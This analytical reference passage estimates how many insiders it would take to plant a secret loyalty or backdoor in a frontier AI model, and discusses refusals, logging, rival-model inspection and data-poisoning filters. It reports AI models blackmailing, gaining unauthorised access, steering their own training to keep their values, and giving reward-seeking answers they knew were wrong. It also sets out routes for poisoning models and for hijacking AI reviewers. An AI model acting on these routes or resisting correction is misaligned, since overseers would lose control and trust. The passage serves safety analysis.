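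Models have behaved inconsistently. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to learn to promote a brand of 3D printer but readily learned to send users' questions to an outside server. In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* tested models from several developers. The models preferred ethical ways of reaching their goals when they had any, but often chose blackmail or other harmful acts, without being told to, when the researchers left them no other way.

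In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A model like that might follow a harmful technical order if it were focused enough on finishing the job. But none of these tests involved the head of a company telling its AI researchers to make the next model loyal to one person, so they give little idea of how often a model would refuse.

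A model's refusal alone also provides less protection than a person's, because a person remembers the request and might talk about it. A model may forget the request when the session ends, and the leader can ask again. If a model refused 95% of the time and each attempt were independent, the chance that it would comply at least once in 50 attempts would be about 92%. Refusals therefore need to trigger an alert that the person giving the orders can't suppress.

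Some models have gone further and reported what they took to be wrongdoing. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, list this among the behaviours that researchers have seen in tests, alongside sabotage, blackmail and lying. They treat whistleblowing as a danger because their memo is about AI in government, where a model that contacts outsiders on its own initiative could leak classified information. Their concern is reasonable, since a model can misunderstand what it sees. But models trained to report only to their boss will be no use if the boss is the one implanting the loyalty. It would be better to let a model report a suspected loyalty to a fixed recipient inside the company whom the chief executive doesn't control, such as a board committee or an embedded evaluator.

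All of this assumes that the leader must use a model with its safeguards in place. Developers also keep "helpful-only" versions, which have had little or no training to refuse. These are useful for safety testing, because it is hard to measure how dangerous a model could be if it refuses dangerous tasks. For example, the Claude models that gained unauthorised access during security tests were deliberately run without their cybersecurity safeguards.

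When Forethought wrote its study in 2025, company employees generally had access to helpful-only models. Forethought expected access to narrow as models became more dangerous, perhaps until only senior leaders had it. It also thought a chief executive might cite productivity or legal risk to demand unmonitored use. Restricting access is a sensible protection against ordinary employees and thieves, but it would leave the most dangerous models with the people who most need watching. A developer could instead require several people, including one from outside the company, to approve each use of such a model, and keep the model away from the systems that train the next generation.

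### The order leaves a record

However much of the work AI does, a human plotter has to tell it what to do. Banerjee thinks these instructions are the easiest part of the plot to watch for. They have to be in something close to ordinary language and specific enough to direct the work, and a person probably can't disguise them easily. They will remain understandable even though the AI systems' own work may become too complex for anyone to follow.

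There is also far less human instruction to review than AI work. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026, and as each agent does more from a single request, human messages become a smaller part of the record. A company could check every message carefully, at least with software, and send the worrying ones to people.

Developers can already search very large records. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that Anthropic used such a search to identify four security tests in which its models had reached the open internet. This was easier than searching for a secret loyalty, because the company knew what kind of event it was looking for. Still, human readers could not have searched on that scale, so the amount of text is no longer a good reason for developers not to look.

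Banerjee's argument depends on the record existing. Darth Sahara (2026) reports in *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* that the setting that left Anthropic's bioweapon filters off on contractors' platforms had also switched off logging. The company discovered this only in April 2026. The gap seems to have been unintentional, but a leader who can waive the rules could create a similar one on purpose. Banerjee's argument therefore works well for a researcher or a foreign recruit who has to use the company's ordinary systems, but it works for a chief executive only if the executive can't control the logs and they cover every capable model, including the helpful-only ones.

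A model that reads the messages may also ignore the instruction it is supposed to catch if it is a copy of a model already loyal to the plotter. The reading therefore has to begin before the first loyal generation is in use, or be done by a model from a different line.

Stored models and training records could deter even a powerful plotter. Davidson imagines that somebody invents a new test five years after a company has planted a loyalty, runs it on a stored copy of the model, and exposes the scheme. The company would also have to deal with its records of the training data. Davidson thinks that for most of a period of very rapid AI progress, a leader who asked for an honest assessment would be told they might well get caught. A company can cheaply strengthen this deterrent by storing copies of its models and training records with an outside body that cannot use them and won't delete them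 on request.

### Rival models as inspectors

The fourth step of the succession argument works because each model descends from the last. Another company's model comes from a different line, so a government that suspected one developer's model could use Banerjee's cross-check, having Claude, Gemini and GPT verify one another's answers.

This depends on the three companies' loyalties being independent. If a principal had an independent 5% chance of compromising each company, the chance of compromising all three would be 1 in 8,000. Independence is a reasonable assumption for a chief executive, who normally controls only one company. It is less reasonable for a foreign state, which might place recruits in several companies and would have better odds at the second after learning how to get into the first.

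Comparing answers would probably miss a loyalty that seldom activates, so rival models would be more useful if they could inspect how a model was made, by reading its training data, the changes to its code and the instructions people gave the AI researchers. They might then find the loyalty even if it never affected an answer during the inspection.

Companies will be reluctant to let a rival's model inspect these records, because they contain the companies' most valuable secrets. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind METR's assessment of its research, and would presumably be even less willing to show it to OpenAI's models. An independent evaluator could run the rival model on isolated computers and release only the findings. That would protect the secrets fairly well, but it would require funding and the company's consent.

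A gap in ability between companies' models would be harder to fix. If one company pulls far ahead, the others' models might be unable to understand its methods or recognise a sophisticated loyalty. A weaker model could still spot a suspicious instruction from a human, because such instructions don't become more complex as AI improves. But the leading company might decline an inspection, so inspections need the backing of customers who can refuse to buy. Forethought recommends that governments get AI for critical systems from several independent providers, which would let them compare systems and switch suppliers.

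### Could the leader trust the result?

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, put a different objection to Davidson. A company that builds a model with a hidden loyalty has shown that models can hide their goals, so its leader should worry that the model is only pretending to be loyal and will seize power for itself. Filan argued that even if the leader were 95% sure the model wasn't pretending, a 1 in 20 chance of causing an AI takeover should look like a bad bet, because people who run AI companies already have comfortable lives.

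Davidson was not convinced, because the leader might have better tests than any outsider and might know that the model could evade other people's tests only because the company had trained it to. If the company was already willing to deploy the model at a 5% risk of misalignment, planting a loyalty might not raise that risk much. Davidson did accept that a coup would probably mean spreading the model further and faster than the leader otherwise would, and that a leader who feared misalignment would hesitate to do that.

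Filan's argument should deter a cautious leader. It gives much less protection against leaders who are reckless, overconfident, or expecting to lose power anyway, and they are probably the most likely to attempt a coup.

### When no human takes part

The danger that Filan described can also arise without any human conspirators. A model might develop goals of its own during training, keep them hidden, and then influence its successor's training so that the successor shares them. Pistillo and colleagues call this a "misalignment cycle". A company that handed its research to such a model would give it access to the training data, the tests and eventually the decisions. Each new generation could be both misaligned and more capable than the last.

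There are early signs of the necessary behaviour. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 sometimes tried to steer its own training to preserve its values. In one training task, the model knew that the published answer was wrong but suspected that giving that answer would earn the reward and that an honest answer would count against it. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, considered how its conduct might shape later training, and avoided dishonest shortcuts partly because they could "poison training data".

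N8 Programs calls these "sparks of scheming" and thinks the models' motives were mostly benevolent. That may be right, but good intentions are not very reassuring in a model that interferes with its own correction, because its developers might have good reason to change the values it is protecting. Influencing its own reward on a single task is still far short of shaping a whole successor. But a model that had gone further might be hard to detect, since standard alignment tests have recently failed to distinguish normal models from ones researchers deliberately trained to be misaligned.

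A misaligned model that reproduces its own goals is not secretly loyal to a person, because it has no principal and nobody planted its goals on purpose. Even if the model's inherited goals happened to favour the company's chief executive, that would be an accident from the executive's point of view, much as xAI described Grok 4's habit of consulting Musk's opinions. The stolen-accounts case also involves no insiders, but it is different because an outsider chose the principal and planted the loyalty.

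Anthropic's August 2026 risk report separates the two dangers, making a distinct claim that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. The distinction matters for prevention because some safeguards work against only one of them. Training records and independent inspection of each new model can help against both. But searching people's instructions for an order to plant a loyalty, testing the model for loyalty to a list of likely principals, and threatening plotters with prison can work only if a human is involved.

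## Estimates of the number in five situations

Nobody appears to have published a numerical estimate of how many insiders it would take to implant a secret loyalty. Several researchers have written about who could do it and how hard it would be, which puts some loose limits on the number.

### What researchers have published

Forethought thought in 2025 that planting a secret loyalty unnoticed was still very difficult, but that a chief executive could do it alone once AI systems did the research. That is an estimate of one insider for a future company, with no estimate for a company in 2025.

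Tom Davidson gave further reasons for the difficulty in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). Models still had haphazard personalities, and a company couldn't predict what tests its customers and staff would run on a released model. More conspirators would not have helped much with either problem, because extra engineers can't control what customers ask. In Davidson's ideal plot, the team that shapes a model's character colludes with the team that tests it, but he didn't say how many members of each team would have to know.

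Banerjee thinks a sophisticated loyalty would probably be too hard for a lone researcher without substantial help from AI. If so, it would take more than one person without that help, but the number could be three or thirty. Nobody has openly built a broad loyalty, so there is no team whose size we could look up.

The closest thing to an explicit count is in a piece of fiction, AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, which has one conspirator and a few unwitting helpers. In August 2027, a chief executive makes his company's models secretly loyal to him. He can't do the technical work and doesn't dare ask his engineers, so he gives the job to an AI model that never refuses and whose conversations nobody logs. A few compliant employees on the security and alignment teams grant him the access he still lacks, because they believe they are helping with a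 confidential investigation into insider threats.

AI Futures Project also considers a version with accomplices, such as the chief security officer and the head of alignment, which would make three conspirators. A larger group would leave fewer colleagues who might report the plot, but powerful AI makes human allies less necessary. AI Futures Project adds that many of today's most prominent authoritarian regimes look more like takeovers by one leader who used people with little knowledge of the plan.

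The scenario's assumptions favour the plotter. It assumes that developers can give models the goals they want, but that nobody can confidently check which goals a model has. It also assumes that one company is well ahead of its rivals and has neglected its security. The scenario shows how one insider could be enough, but it isn't evidence that one would be enough at a company with better controls. Members of the group put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, provided that AI itself doesn't take over. That range depends on much more than the number of accomplices, so an assessor can't infer from it how many insiders are needed.

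### The five situations

The ranges in this table are this reference's own judgements, made by applying the approval-counting method to a typical frontier developer. Nobody has tested them. They depend heavily on the assumption that the developer reliably blocks model swaps.

| Situation | Plausible hidden behaviour | Headcount | Unwitting helpers | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
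| An outsider who can only put text on the public web | A simple backdoor, or a slight general preference | 0 | Data engineers who collect the text | The text gets through the filters, and its effect survives post-training |
| A post-training employee or contractor, where the developer keeps poor data records | A simple backdoor or a narrow loyalty | 1–2 | Colleagues who accept the data into the main training run, and those who approve the release | The plotter can test the finished model |
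| The same person, where the developer records all data and every change needs a second approval | A narrow loyalty | 2–4 | Release managers who see only test scores | An honest approver would recognise the planted data |
| An executive who can waive the rules, while people still do the research | A narrow loyalty | 1–3 | Staff who grant access or skip a check when asked | Whoever builds the loyalty has to know what it is for |
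| An executive who commands an automated research workforce | A broad loyalty that passes to later models | 1–2 | A few staff who grant access, and people who sign off the release | The AI systems obey, and nobody independent sees the order |

The estimate for an outsider is zero because the plan needs nobody inside the company, but it may still fail. A bigger team of outsiders would face the same obstacles as a single outsider, since none of them could see the filters or the training settings. Perhaps no number of outsiders could implant something as precise as a loyalty to one person.

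A well-placed specialist employed in post-training could probably plant a narrow loyalty alone, but would need a second conspirator if a different team is responsible for the finished model or the audits. Contractors are more likely to need an accomplice because they can't test how their data changed the model.

If the developer records all data and requires a second approval, the plot needs at least two insiders, the author and the approver. It needs a third if the audits are secret and the plotters won't release a model without knowing whether it will pass. It needs a fourth if a separate team compares the records with the data the training run used and would notice something odd. The range stops at four because few developers are likely to have more than four independent jobs whose honest holders would spot a narrow loyalty, though the number could be higher at a company that did. If each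 conspirator had a 1% chance of leaking per year, leaks alone would give four conspirators about an 18% chance of exposure over five years, compared with 5% for one.

The executive can dismiss or bypass the approvers, so the number needed falls to the people who have to do the work. The executive may be able to deceive an engineer who only has to move a file, but could hardly deceive a specialist who has to design a loyalty to a particular executive and check that the model has it. The most likely number is therefore two, the executive and a specialist. An executive with the right skills and access might manage alone, and one who can't bypass the head of testing might need a third person.

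This range is lower than the one for an employee under full controls, even though the leader and the employee could work at the same company under the same rules. An assessor who reports "two to four" for that company includes the risk from its staff but not from its leaders.

An executive with an automated workforce needs no specialist, and needs a second conspirator only if someone the executive can't overrule would notice the plot, such as a colleague who controls and reads the logs. This situation didn't fully exist in late 2026, but Pistillo and colleagues describe a recent Anthropic project in which AI agents designed every experiment and people did little except set the direction.

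A broad loyalty appears only in the last row because people might not be able to build one without a great deal of AI help. If an ordinary employee had that help, the range for poorly recorded data would stay at one or two insiders, but the employee could plant something far more dangerous. A company that tracks only the number of insiders needed would miss this change.

### Changing one assumption

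Some assumptions move the ranges a lot and others barely at all. These results are also this reference's own judgements.

| Changed assumption | Situation affected | Range before | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loyalty needs a hundred times more data than a simple backdoor | All five | As above | No change, though some plans become less likely to work |
| The approver reads only a small sample, and the plan needs few examples | Employee under full controls | 2–4 | 1–3 |
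| Every reviewer is a copy of one AI model | Employee under full controls | 2–4 | 1–2 |
| One engineer can swap the finished model | Employee under full controls | 2–4 | 1 |
| An intruder has stolen every account the plan needs | Employee, with or without full controls | 1–4 | 0 |
| The AI systems refuse, and report the order to someone independent | Executive with an automated workforce | 1–2 | At least 2, and perhaps no number would work |

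The hundredfold increase doesn't require more people, but it raises the chance that somebody sees a poisoned example. Suppose a fine-tuning set has 100,000 examples, and the approver reads 100 of them at random and recognises any poisoned one. If the plan needs 90 poisoned examples, the approver has about a 9% chance of finding one, and a lone plotter might take the risk. If it needs 9,000, the approver is almost certain to find one, so the plotter has to recruit the approver or give up. A loyalty that needs more data therefore makes the lower end of the range, two people, more reliable, but only if somebody reads the data.

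Filtering affects the outsider more. Against the filter that Banerjee and Aarne imagine, which catches 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker would have to publish 25 million documents instead of 250,000. That is still only 0.03% of their 100-trillion-token dataset and requires no insiders. But 25 million pages with a common purpose would be hard to hide from other internet users, and even harder to hide from the developer.

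The ranges for both executives stay the same, because neither executive depends on an approver reading the data and the extra computing time is small for someone who controls the company's budget.

Replacing human reviewers with copies of one model weakens review far more, because the copies share blind spots. If five reviewers each miss 20% of bad changes, all five will miss about 1 in 3,000 when their mistakes are independent, but 1 in 5 when they all make the same mistakes. Real copies would probably fall in between, since they might receive different instructions or see different parts of the change.

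The larger problem is that one person may be able to compromise all five at once. In *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, Davidson describes a hidden password that removes a model's safeguards, and warns that an attacker could use it to hijack the models that might have reported the attack. If the same model also runs the audits and checks the data records, a plotter needs no accomplice if they can alter that model themselves, and otherwise only one person who can. Human staff would probably not make up for this. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from OpenAI's own reports that the company escalated for review only between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its internal coding agents' sessions.

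A developer can avoid most of this by having a person, or a model from another company, give one of the approvals, and by preventing anyone who trains the main model from changing the reviewer. That brings the range back to about two to four insiders without slowing every check to human speed.

Model swaps matter even more. Davidson suspected that, in January 2026, frontier companies could not reliably prevent them. If so, the range of two to four did not apply to any of those companies then, however carefully they recorded their data. An assessor should therefore check whether a company can prevent swaps before spending weeks on its approval rules for training data.

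The last row of the table is the most hopeful. An executive whose AI systems refuse the order would again need to find a human specialist, and would also have to recruit anyone who had been warned by the refusal. That might be impossible if the warning reached an outside body. But this holds only if every version of the AI systems that the executive can use behaves the same way, including those with no safeguards.

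### Common mistakes

The number of poisoned documents an attack needs does not determine how many insiders it needs. One person can write 250 poisoned documents, but that does not show that one insider is enough to implant a secret loyalty, because whether an employee could get the documents into the training data depends on the company's controls.

People also confuse the headcount with the number of people who have access. Banerjee's upper figure of 2,000 technical insiders is the number of possible plotters across the frontier companies, and a plan might still need only one of them. A larger pool does make an attempt more likely. If each person who could act alone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt is about 18% a year with 2,000 such people and about 2% with 200. Cutting access therefore makes an attempt less likely but leaves the headcount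 at one, while requiring a second approval can raise the headcount without removing anyone's access. A developer needs to do both, and should report the two numbers separately.

Counting only the insiders needed for the best-guarded route overestimates the number. Companies tend to describe the controls they are proudest of, and an assessor who relies on their account may never ask about, for example, reward software supplied by an outside firm. If one person can change that software without being noticed, one insider is enough, however many people approve the post-training data.

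The opposite error is to take the lowest number across routes that lead to different results. An outsider may be able to plant a simple backdoor with no inside conspirators, but that doesn't mean a loyalty to a particular executive could be planted without them. The assessor has to decide which hidden behaviour matters, then find the smallest number among the routes that could produce it.
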